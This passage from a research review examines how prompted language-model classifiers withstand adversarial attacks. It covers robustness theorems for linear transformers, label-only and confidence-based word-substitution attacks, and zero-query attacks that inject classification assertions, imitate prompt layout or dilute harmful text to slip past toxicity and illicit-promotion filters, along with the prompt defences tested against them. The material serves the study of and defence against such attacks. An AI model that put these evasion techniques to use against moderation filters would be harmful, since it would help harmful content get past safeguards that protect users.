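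Fu and Wang prove an upper limit on the error under this attack. The limit falls as the training radius ε grows, and it is lowest when the matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions, are neither very large nor very small. A large singular value reduces the size of the input changes that training covers. For example, if the matrix stretches one direction fourfold, training against embedded changes of length 1 covers original changes in that direction only up to length 0.25. A very small singular value almost erases a direction that the prediction may need.

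This doesn't contradict the theorem about unlimited changes, because here each altered demonstration has to stay near the original. Fu and Wang say their result explains why training on altered embeddings protects language models from harmful prompts made of real tokens. But the "original" inputs in their proof are also continuous, so the proof applies to tokens only by analogy.

### Adversarial training against altered test inputs

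The strongest guarantee concerns an attacker who can change only the test input. In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), Kumano considers tasks with two classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions centered at opposite points, μ and −μ. Each task applies one random rotation to both distributions, and the model must infer the rotation from N clean demonstrations. The attacker may move the test input by up to ε√d, which must be less than the length of μ because otherwise the attacker could cancel the average difference between the classes.

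The theorem compares the model with the best possible classifier, one that knows the task completely and faces the same attacker. For a linear transformer trained adversarially on T tasks,

error under attack − lowest possible error under attack ≲ 1/√T + 1/N

The symbol ≲ hides a constant that depends on the task and the model. Both T and N must grow for the right-hand side to approach zero. The inequality also assumes that the model has at least r layers, where r is the number of different noise levels among the directions that help to separate the classes. That depth is sufficient but not always necessary. In a simulation with r = 10, a two-layer model came close to the best possible result.

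With ordinary training, by contrast, a gap remains even with unlimited tasks and demonstrations if r is at least 2. The model learns to weight each feature by its mean divided by its variance, μᵢ/λᵢ, but the best weight under attack is μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ), where τ increases with the strength of the attack.

Suppose that feature A has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 in the positive class, while feature B has a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.04. The negative class is the mirror image. Each mean is two standard deviations from zero, so without an attacker the features are equally informative. But an attacker who can move the input by a distance of 1 can easily cancel the 0.4. For this attacker τ is about 0.86, which gives:

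| Training | Weights, A to B | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 to 5 | 0.2% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 2.4 to 1 | 1.5% | 14% |

The adversarially trained model relies mostly on A, which is harder to cancel, and makes more than six times as many errors on unaltered inputs. Kumano proves that this trade-off between accuracy and robustness persists with unlimited data. It disappears if all the useful features are equally noisy, because both kinds of training then produce the same relative weights.

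Robustness can require more demonstrations too. When there are many features and the attacker can almost cancel the difference between the classes, one demonstration is enough to come within a fixed margin of the lowest possible error without an attack, but coming equally close to the lowest possible error under attack takes a number of demonstrations proportional to the square root of the number of features. The constant of proportionality is unknown.

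Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with softmax attention to classify images from categories absent from training. On Caltech-256, attacks reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 23.8% after ordinary training, but only from 74.6% to 62.4% after adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy fell from 77.4% to 27.6% after ordinary training and from 67.0% to 52.8% after adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore reduced accuracy without an attack more on Tiny ImageNet than on Caltech-256, and improved accuracy under attack less. These results show that its benefit extends beyond linear attention, at least for images.

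The most important assumption is that every task is a rotated version of the same two clouds. The "unseen" tasks are new but have the same means and noise levels as the training tasks. The main theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible weights. Kumano's proof that gradient-based training reaches them covers only a two-layer model in which a single matrix changes. Kumano used generative AI to help formulate and prove the results, and reports checking all the proofs.

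*Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025) had earlier reached a similar but weaker conclusion for a single linear layer. That model also trains on attacked inputs from many classification tasks and then receives clean demonstrations of a new one. Kumano and colleagues attribute its robustness to a focus on features that strongly predict the label. They also found that the model loses accuracy and needs many demonstrations.

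According to the later paper, their proof covers only two sizes of feature, large and small, and bounds the average margin by which the model is right under attack, not its accuracy. Average margin and accuracy can differ greatly. If nine answers in ten are wrong by 0.1 and the tenth is right by 10, the average margin is +0.91 but accuracy is 10%.

### Positional encoding

Transformers need some way to represent the order of their input, and one method is to add a trainable vector for each position. In *Impact of Positional Encoding* (2026), He and Xing argue that this method makes in-context learning more vulnerable. Their model has one layer with softmax attention, and the task is again linear regression. The attacker may change the features of both the demonstrations and the test input, but not the labels, and the total size of the changes can't exceed ε.

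The theorems concern the generalisation gap, which is the loss on new tasks minus the loss on the training tasks. With m training prompts of t demonstrations each, the upper limit under attack is proportional to

A · Φ / √(mt) + C (√d + ε) / √m, where Φ = 1 / (1 − √(d/t) − ε/√t)

A grows only slowly with t, and C limits how far positional encoding can shift the model's solution. Without positional encoding, the second term disappears. The formula holds only if ε is less than √t − √d.

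For five features and an attack of size 1, Φ is 2.05 with 40 demonstrations and 1.34 with 160. Without an attack, it would be 1.55 and 1.21, so the longer prompt also reduces the attack's effect. This assumes that the attacker's total change is fixed. If the attacker can instead change each demonstration by a fixed amount, ε grows in proportion to √t and the term ε/√t stays constant. Anwar and colleagues saw the same difference in trained models, where longer prompts helped against a fixed number of altered demonstrations but not against a fixed share of them.

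He and Xing derive the limit on the gap for models with positional encoding by adding a term to the limit for models without it, so the limit with positional encoding had to be larger. The true gaps could still be equal, so the formula doesn't establish that positional encoding causes harm. A small gap also doesn't mean a small error, because a model that does equally badly on training tasks and new ones has no gap.

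Their simulations are better evidence. With 309 training tasks, models with trainable positional encoding had a larger gap, both with and without an attack. But the researchers started the encoding at 25 times its standard size. Models with rotary encoding, which has no trainable position values, had about the same gap as models with no encoding. Llama and many other current language models use rotary encoding, so even if the conclusion is correct, it has little bearing on them.

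### Size and shifts in the task

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, make the most direct claim about size. Their adversary doesn't edit the prompt at all. It changes which regression tasks the model receives, and the demonstrations remain correct for the new tasks. The limit ρ is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution of tasks has to move to become another. For one layer of linear attention trained on clean data, they state that

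worst-case loss ≤ ordinary loss + C₁ ρ √(d/m) + ρ² / (2√N) + a small remainder

In this formula, m is the dimension of each attention head (the length of the vectors the head compares) and N is the number of demonstrations. The researchers conclude that the tolerated shift grows in proportion to √m.

That conclusion doesn't follow for large models, because the term ρ²/(2√N) doesn't shrink as m grows. Take d = 16, N = 100 and C₁ = 1, and allow the loss to rise by 1, ignoring the remainder. The largest tolerated shift is then:

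| Head dimension m | From the full formula | If it grew with √m |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 64 | 1.71 | 1.91 |
| 256 | 2.62 | 3.82 |
| 1,024 | 3.39 | 7.64 |
| Unlimited | 4.47 | Unlimited |

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the number of extra demonstrations needed grows with ρ². But N has to increase 16-fold to keep ρ²/(2√N) constant when ρ doubles.

A more serious problem is that the proof assumes the benefit of size, introducing the factor √(d/m) through "scaling assumptions" without deriving it. According to the paper's first lemma, the trained model performs ridge regression, whose predictions don't depend on head dimension. If the lemma is right, a larger head makes no difference. The lemma is also doubtful, because a single linear attention layer can take one step of gradient descent but can't in general compute the full ridge solution.

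The researchers also treat sensitivity to the task as a weakness, but a good model's prediction should change with the task, because the correct answer does. A model that ignored its demonstrations would have no sensitivity to the task and do badly on most new tasks. The researchers report checking key derivations with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, but this can't justify an assumption. In their simulations, the tolerated shift did grow roughly with the square root of m.

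They also tested 21 language models with up to 7 billion weights by reversing the labels of some demonstrations, which is a different attack from the one in the theorem. They recorded the largest share of reversed labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. With eight demonstrations, this share was 0.44 for the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights, 0.51 for the one with 1.5 billion and 0.59 for the one with 3 billion. The paper describes tests with at most half of the labels reversed, so it is unclear where the last two figures come from.

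Larger models weren't always more robust. With four demonstrations, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.57 and the 3-billion-parameter one scored 0.60. A Cerebras model with 24 layers scored 0.20, while a smaller one with 12 layers scored 0.30. Models that were less than 70% accurate without an attack scored near zero almost by definition, which probably explains much of the 0.90 correlation between that accuracy and robustness.

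### Comparison with language models

Tests on larger language models only partly support the claims about size. A model with 70 billion weights was more robust than one with 13 billion, but mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, don't clearly follow this pattern.

The theorems don't clearly predict either result. In Meta's LLaMA-2 family, the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter models have the same head dimension of 128, so the formula in *Bigger Is Safer* gives no reason to expect a difference. The models have 40 and 80 layers, but in the worked example for Li and colleagues' bound, almost all of the benefit of depth came within the first eight. Mixture-of-experts models get their extra weights from the feed-forward layers between attention layers, and the linear transformers in these proofs have no feed-forward layers. Larger language models also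 usually train on more data, and none of the theorems separates the effect of more data from the effect of size.

Some of the theorems apply to models without adversarial training. Li and colleagues give an upper limit on the error of such a model, but only for repeated copies of one kind of misleading demonstration. Kumano proves that ordinary training falls short of the best possible robustness to altered test inputs. How far it falls short depends on the task, so the proof doesn't show that every ordinarily trained model is easy to attack.

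None of these papers proves anything about discrete text, though a continuous guarantee could in principle be useful there. If a model's answer stayed the same for every embedding within a certain distance of the original, it would also stay the same for every replacement token within that distance, so nobody would have to test those tokens one by one. To apply this to a prompted classifier, researchers would need a guarantee that covers a deep softmax model and a distance large enough to include real synonyms, and the existing proofs provide neither.

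## Attacks that use no gradients

The errors an attacker can cause depend on the classifier and the permitted changes, not on what the attacker sees. An attacker with unlimited queries could try every permitted version of a text and find any that fools the classifier, even if it returned only a label. Hiding gradients or probabilities makes this search harder, so it protects the classifier only if attackers run out of queries, money or time. An attacker who can't query the target is worse off, because they can't check whether an alteration works.

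### What an attacker loses when probabilities are hidden

In the earlier example, TextFooler kept the change from "clever" to "crafty" because it lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.61. An attacker who could see only the label would have seen "positive" both times and learned almost nothing.

Suppose a text has five words with ten acceptable substitutes each, and the label changes only if the attacker replaces two particular words together. An attacker who sees the scores can rank the words in five queries, then try ten substitutes for the most important word and ten for the next, for a total of about 25 queries. An attacker who sees only the label gets the same answer from all 50 single replacements and still has 1,000 possible pairs to try. If three words have to change together, the attacker with scores needs about 35 queries, while the attacker with only the label has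 10,000 possible combinations to try.

Some label-only attacks avoid this blind search by starting from a heavily altered text that the model already mislabels. They then restore or improve words one at a time, checking that the label stays wrong. This takes many queries and can leave the text further from the original than necessary.

### Asking the model how confident it is

Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, replace the hidden probabilities with the model's stated confidence. They prompt the model for several guesses at the label (20 for SST-2), then prompt it to rate each guess on a five-step scale from "lowest" to "highest". They score these ratings from 1 to 5 and use each label's share of the total as its probability.

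Suppose the model guesses "positive" 16 times with high confidence (4) and "negative" 4 times with low confidence (2). Ignoring some small starting values in the formula, the share for "positive" is 64 / (64 + 8), or 0.89. If a substitution changes this to 12 positive and 8 negative guesses, all with medium confidence (3), the share falls to 0.60. The predicted label is still "positive", but the attacker knows from the lower share that the substitution helped.

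The search picks up to five words at random, tries near-synonyms for each, and keeps those that lower the share of the current label. Altered texts must stay above a similarity limit of 0.84. Formento and colleagues compared this attack with two label-only programs, TextHoaxer and SSPAttack, which both start from a heavily altered text. The success rates are shares of initially correct predictions:

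| Model and task | Clean accuracy | TextHoaxer | SSPAttack | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, SST-2 | 90.6% | 8.4% | 9.7% | 19.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, AG News | 61.6% | 19.4% | 26.7% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, StrategyQA | 60.2% | 24.7% | 29.7% | 45.7% |
| Mistral 7B, SST-2 | 87.9% | 16.1% | 14.1% | 17.9% |
| Mistral 7B, AG News | 66.0% | 26.4% | 20.0% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B, StrategyQA | 59.9% | 26.2% | 31.0% | 39.3% |

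The new attack did best in every row, but its use of stated confidence may not be the reason. It also starts from the original text and makes one change at a time, while the other two programs work backwards from a distorted version. A fairer test would run the same forward search without the confidence ratings. The highest success rates came on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions on which both models were only about 60% accurate. The models' stated confidence was least informative there. Llama's confidence scored 0.66 on StrategyQA and 0.97 on SST-2, on a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance. The high success rates on StrategyQA are probably due more to the models' unsteady answers than to guidance from their stated confidence.

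On SST-2 with Llama, the new attack and SSPAttack both fooled the model roughly nine times per 1,000 queries. The new attack averaged 22 queries per text, including failed attempts, and SSPAttack averaged 11, but the new attack succeeded about twice as often. The new attack's advantage looks larger when only successful attacks are counted, because those averaged 26 queries, compared with 83 for SSPAttack and 171 for TextHoaxer.

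An attacker must also be able to request the confidence ratings. A spammer controls only the test input, and the operator's system normally returns one label or silently removes the post. Formento and colleagues have in mind systems that display a confidence level to users or let them write the prompt. They also argue that score access is unrealistic because commercial services return only text, but this depends on the service's interface.

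The researchers expect the attack to be stronger on better-calibrated models. Their test of GPT-4o doesn't support this, since it was better than the smaller models at stating its confidence and also more robust to word substitutions. An attacker could also target the stated confidence, which is the subject of *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025). That would matter to an operator who sends only low-confidence cases to a human reviewer.

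### Attacks that see only the label

Research on label-only attacks began with small classifiers. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) credits Maheshwary and colleagues with the first such attack on text, which used a genetic search, and describes all the later ones as replacing single words to fool a single model. Its own attack rewrites whole sentences to mislead systems that first retrieve material and then draw a conclusion from it. Retrieval-based ICL has the same two stages, so such an attack could in principle disrupt both the choice of demonstrations and the classification.

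*PivotAttack* searches for the words that keep a model's prediction from changing. It holds a candidate group of words fixed, randomly alters the others, and records how often the label stays the same. In the review "shaping one great character interaction throughline", fixing "great" kept the label stable only when "character" was fixed too. The program then replaces the words in the group with near-synonyms. To save queries, it skips texts whose label rarely changes under random masking and uses a statistical rule to focus the remaining queries on the most promising groups.

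With 100 queries per text, it changed the predicted label this often:

| Model | Yelp | Yahoo | MR | Amazon | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 9.7% | 39.7% | 47.5% | 15.5% | 30.6% |
| Gemma 3, prompted | 39.8% | 88.7% | 62.2% | 34.9% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, prompted | 16.1% | 93.5% | 44.1% | 21.8% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 3.9% | 46.2% | 32.1% | 6.5% | 29.6% |

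Hiding probabilities did not protect the prompted models. Their training affected the success rate much more than the choice of attack program did. On SST-2, fine-tuning Qwen reduced the success rate from 52.6% to 29.6%, whereas the eight attack programs tested on Gemma 3 all scored between 49.2% and 54.6%. The method's main idea contributed only part of its success. In an attack on an older neural network, choosing the group of words at random lowered the success rate on MR from 50.6% to 46.0%.

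On Yahoo, all eight programs changed more than 80% of the prompted models' answers, and *PivotAttack* did so by altering only about 1% of the words. This suggests that many of those answers were already close to changing. A control that substitutes random synonyms would show how many of them were.

Neither the prompted models in these tests nor those that Formento and colleagues attacked received demonstrations. Demonstrations might make the predictions more stable, as fine-tuning did for Qwen, or might not help. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) also attacks classification by language models with label-only access, and gives the attacker 50 sample texts. None of these studies shows how well a classifier prompted with demonstrations withstands a label-only attack.

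The two studies with detailed results also show how much an attack's success rate depends on the experiment. Both ran TextHoaxer on SST-2 with prompted models. In one study, it succeeded on 8.4% of the texts for Llama 3 8B and 16.1% for Mistral 7B. In the other, it succeeded on 42.5% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 50.3% for Gemma 3. The studies used different models and perhaps different similarity limits.

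### Attacks carried from one model to another

DecodingTrust, a 2023 study, was an early test of transfer. According to Yu and colleagues, it tested whether texts altered to cause errors in the open models Alpaca and Vicuna would also cause errors in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those tests used no demonstrations, and the models are now several generations old.

To test transfer on RTE with retrieval-based ICL, Yu and colleagues built attacks on one model and applied the altered texts unchanged to others, including Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. Most attacks had a success rate of 15% to 40% on models of similar size, measured as the relative fall in accuracy. A fall of that size would take a classifier from 73% accuracy, where LLaMA-2-7B started, to between 62% and 44%. Attacks built directly on LLaMA-2-7B had higher success rates, from 63% to 98% against the three retrieval methods.

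Some of the damage that transferred between models may have occurred because some altered RTE texts were hard to read or no longer clearly fitted their original labels, rather than because the attack fooled the models. Applying the same number of random substitutions would separate this effect from transfer.

advICL, the attack on the wording of demonstrations, did not transfer between models. It had little success to transfer, since its ASR on LLaMA-2-7B was only 19% to 28% on this task with retrieved demonstrations. Its edits also respond to small changes in one model's probabilities, and another model may not be undecided about the same input. Label swaps did transfer, but they worked less well on models tuned to follow instructions. Altered demonstrations can still transfer, as ICLPoison's effect on GPT-4 showed.

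The largest LLaMA-2 model, with 70 billion weights, had an average attack success rate about 6 points lower than the 13-billion version. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models are more robust. But the test can't establish that, because they built the attacks on a smaller model. If the 13-billion model shares more of that model's mistakes, it will do worse even if both larger models are equally easy to attack directly. The researchers also ran the 70-billion model with its weights rounded to 8 bits, although they cite a study in which such compression barely affected robustness.

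Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, was as vulnerable as the smaller Mistral-7B-Instruct or slightly more so. Mixtral's router assigns each token to parts of the network, and Yu and colleagues suggest that altered words may cause it to choose less suitable parts. They did not examine the router's choices, and earlier research on images found that mixture-of-experts models were less vulnerable.

### Attacks prepared without queries

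He et al. designed attacks that don't require querying the target model. They tested them on three binary classification tasks: classifying sentiment in SST-2, detecting toxic comments, and detecting posts that promote illicit goods or services. The main classifier was Llama 3.1 8B (2024) with 32 random demonstrations. They then tried the most successful attacks on DeepSeek V3.1 (2025) through its official interface.

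The attacks change the test input in three ways. One adds assertions about how the text should be classified. Another imitates the layout of the prompt, which makes it unclear which text the model is supposed to label. A third dilutes the harmful text with a large amount of other material. The table gives the fall in recall in percentage points, with the relative fall in brackets:

| Change | Task | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek V3.1 |
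|---|---|---|---|
| Assertions | Toxicity | 69.2 (78%) | 8.0 (10%) |
| Assertions | Illicit promotion | 78.9 (83%) | 60.2 (80%) |
| Assertions | Sentiment | 95.3 (100%) | 19.6 (20%) |
| Layout imitation | Toxicity | 88.4 (100%) | 82.2 (98%) |
| Layout imitation | Illicit promotion | 95.7 (100%) | 74.8 (100%) |
| Layout imitation | Sentiment | 95.3 (100%) | 87.9 (90%) |
| Dilution | Toxicity | 83.2 (94%) | 40.8 (49%) |
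| Dilution | Illicit promotion | 47.9 (50%) | 14.5 (19%) |
| Dilution | Sentiment | 95.3 (100%) | 97.9 (100%) |

Layout imitation was consistent across the two models, and DeepSeek lost 75 to 88 points to it. He and colleagues describe the assertions as consistent too, but DeepSeek lost between 8 and 60 points to them, and most of the effect disappeared on two of the three tasks. Dilution also worked much less well on DeepSeek, except on sentiment.

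That exception may be partly a labelling problem. A toxic comment is still toxic when harmless text surrounds it, and a filter should catch it. But if someone adds a lot of positive text to a negative film review, the whole may well be positive. The sentiment results for dilution are therefore poor evidence of an error, since the classifier may be right to change its answer.

The paper also doesn't make clear how many demonstrations DeepSeek received. According to the text, DeepSeek did best with none, but the caption of the table comparing the two models refers to 32. If DeepSeek received none, its results concern ordinary prompting, not in-context learning.

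In the Llama tests, the attacker had slightly more information than the threat model assumes, because He and colleagues tried many versions of each attack on the Llama classifier and reported the best ones. For layout imitation, they also left out added texts that this classifier had wrongly flagged, which an attacker could identify only by querying it. Choosing the best version mattered on illicit promotion, where the relative fall in recall from layout imitation ranged from 18% to 100% depending on superficial choices. On toxicity, the fall was 100% for every choice, so the attack did not depend on choosing the best version. The DeepSeek results are a better test of an attack without queries, because the researchers chose the versions using another model.

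### Why older attacks appear ineffective

He et al. conclude that traditional word-level attacks do not work on in-context learning, whereas Yu et al. found large drops in accuracy. The results differ because the attacks He et al. tested could search only against BERT, not the prompted model. Most of these attacks, including two that alter characters, had a negligible effect, and TextFooler had a limited one.

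BERT was also a poor stand-in for Llama. Its accuracy on the three tasks was 91% to 95%, but two models can reach the right answers by relying on different words. Attacks that Yu and colleagues transferred between language models succeeded 15% to 40% of the time. He and colleagues' threat model allows an open language model as the stand-in, which would have been a stronger test.

The comparison is also uneven because the attacks are allowed different kinds of changes. The three newer attacks leave the original text intact but add a lot to it, and diluted texts are many times longer. He and colleagues' formula includes a penalty for large changes, but their own attacks do not use it. They acknowledge that the extra length could draw the attention of moderators or automated checks, but did not test whether people notice it.

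A classifier can therefore resist transferred synonyms and still fail when an outsider's text interferes with the structure of the prompt. Limiting queries hinders searches that use the classifier's feedback but does not prevent this interference, so an operator has to consider both.

### Prompt defences and their cost

He and colleagues tested three defences that don't change the model's weights, all on Llama 3.1 8B. The most successful replaced 10% to 15% of the demonstrations with attacked texts and their true labels, much as DARD does with retrieved examples. In the toxicity task, this reduced the fall in recall from 62.2 to 4.6 points for assertions and from 83.2 to 26.2 points for dilution, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary text by 2.4 points. It didn't help against layout imitation on any task.

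The second defence adds a warning to the prompt. It had no effect on layout imitation or on any of the sentiment attacks. At best, it reduced the damage from dilution on toxicity by 39.4 points. Most versions lowered accuracy by less than one point on toxicity and sentiment, but one lowered it by 14.5 points on illicit promotion.

The third defence replaces the recognisable markers in the prompt's layout with random strings that an outsider can't guess. According to the paper's introduction, this reduces the success of layout imitation by up to 99.1% on illicit promotion, but the results for the defence on its own show no reduction. Llama apparently followed the imitated layout even though it no longer matched the real one.

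Combining all three worked better. The table below shows the recall implied by the reported improvements, assuming that He and colleagues used the undefended classifier's recall under attack as the baseline. Several of the resulting values are almost exactly 100%, which is consistent with that assumption.

| Task and setting | Accuracy lost on ordinary text | Recall, assertions | Recall, layout imitation | Recall, dilution |
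|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, no defence | – | 26% | 0% | 5% |
| Toxicity, stronger setting | 11.6 points | 83% | 94% | 100% |
| Toxicity, cheaper setting | 4.2 points | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| Illicit promotion, no defence | – | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| Illicit promotion, stronger setting | 11.0 points | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Illicit promotion, cheaper setting | 7.1 points | 30% | 32% | 100% |
| Sentiment, no defence | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |
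| Sentiment, combined defence | 2.5 points | 100% | 53% | 100% |

According to the abstract, a combined defence effectively mitigates all the attacks while lowering accuracy by less than 5%. No setting achieves this on toxicity or illicit promotion. The settings that stop layout imitation on those tasks lower accuracy by 11.6 and 11.0 points, which more than doubles the number of errors on ordinary text. On toxicity, the setting that lowers accuracy by less than 5 points leaves layout imitation completely effective. The claim is closest to true for sentiment, although the defended classifier still misses almost half of the negative reviews that imitate the layout.

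A recall of 100% may also be a warning sign, because the undefended classifier caught only 88% of toxic comments when nobody was attacking it. The model may have learned to flag any text that contains these additions, since every demonstration that has them in the attacked prompts carries the harmful label. He and colleagues note that harmless messages often contain assertions like the ones they add, but they measured the defences' side effects only on ordinary texts. They would have to make the same additions to harmless posts to find out how many the defended filter would block.

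The researchers did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence. The attacked demonstrations and the attacked test inputs contain the same kinds of additions, so the tests don't cover an attacker who phrases an assertion differently or finds another way to confuse the layout. The researchers also recommend checking for unusually long inputs, which would address dilution more directly than a warning does, but they did not test how many harmless posts this check would flag.

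### The missing comparison

If every attacker has the same permitted changes and the same computing budget, and each uses the best possible method, accuracy under attack should follow this order:

A(gradients) ≤ A(scores) ≤ A(labels) ≤ A(no queries)

An attacker with more access can always ignore the extra information, so it can't make the best attack weaker. The published success rates on SST-2 go largely the other way:

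| Access | Attack | Model | Demonstrations | Permitted change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | TextFooler, run by Yu and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B | 8 | Near-synonyms | 43.7% |
| Stated confidence | Formento and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 0 | Near-synonyms for up to five words | 19.7% |
| Label-only | *PivotAttack* | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | Near-synonyms, 100 queries | 52.6% |
| Zero-query | Layout imitation, by He and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | Long additions | 100% |

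The last figure also covers only negative reviews. The models, prompts and permitted changes all differ between rows, so the table can't show whether attackers do better when they see less. It has no row for gradient attacks because Qiang and colleagues used gradients on the demonstrations, not on the test input.

A useful experiment would take one model with a fixed set of demonstrations and attack the same correctly classified inputs at every level of access to the model. All attackers would choose from the same list of substitutes, under the same limits on changes in meaning and on the number of altered words. Each would get the same number of model runs, counting backward passes, and the zero-query attacker would use its runs on a stand-in model. Random substitutions would show how many predictions change without guidance, and human readers would check whether the original labels still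 hold. Attacks that add long text would need a separate test, in which attackers with access to scores or gradients could add it too.

Comparing score-based with label-only attacks would show how much protection an operator gains by hiding probabilities, and comparing label-only with zero-query attacks would show how much blocking repeated queries adds. None of these studies makes either comparison on a single prompted classifier.
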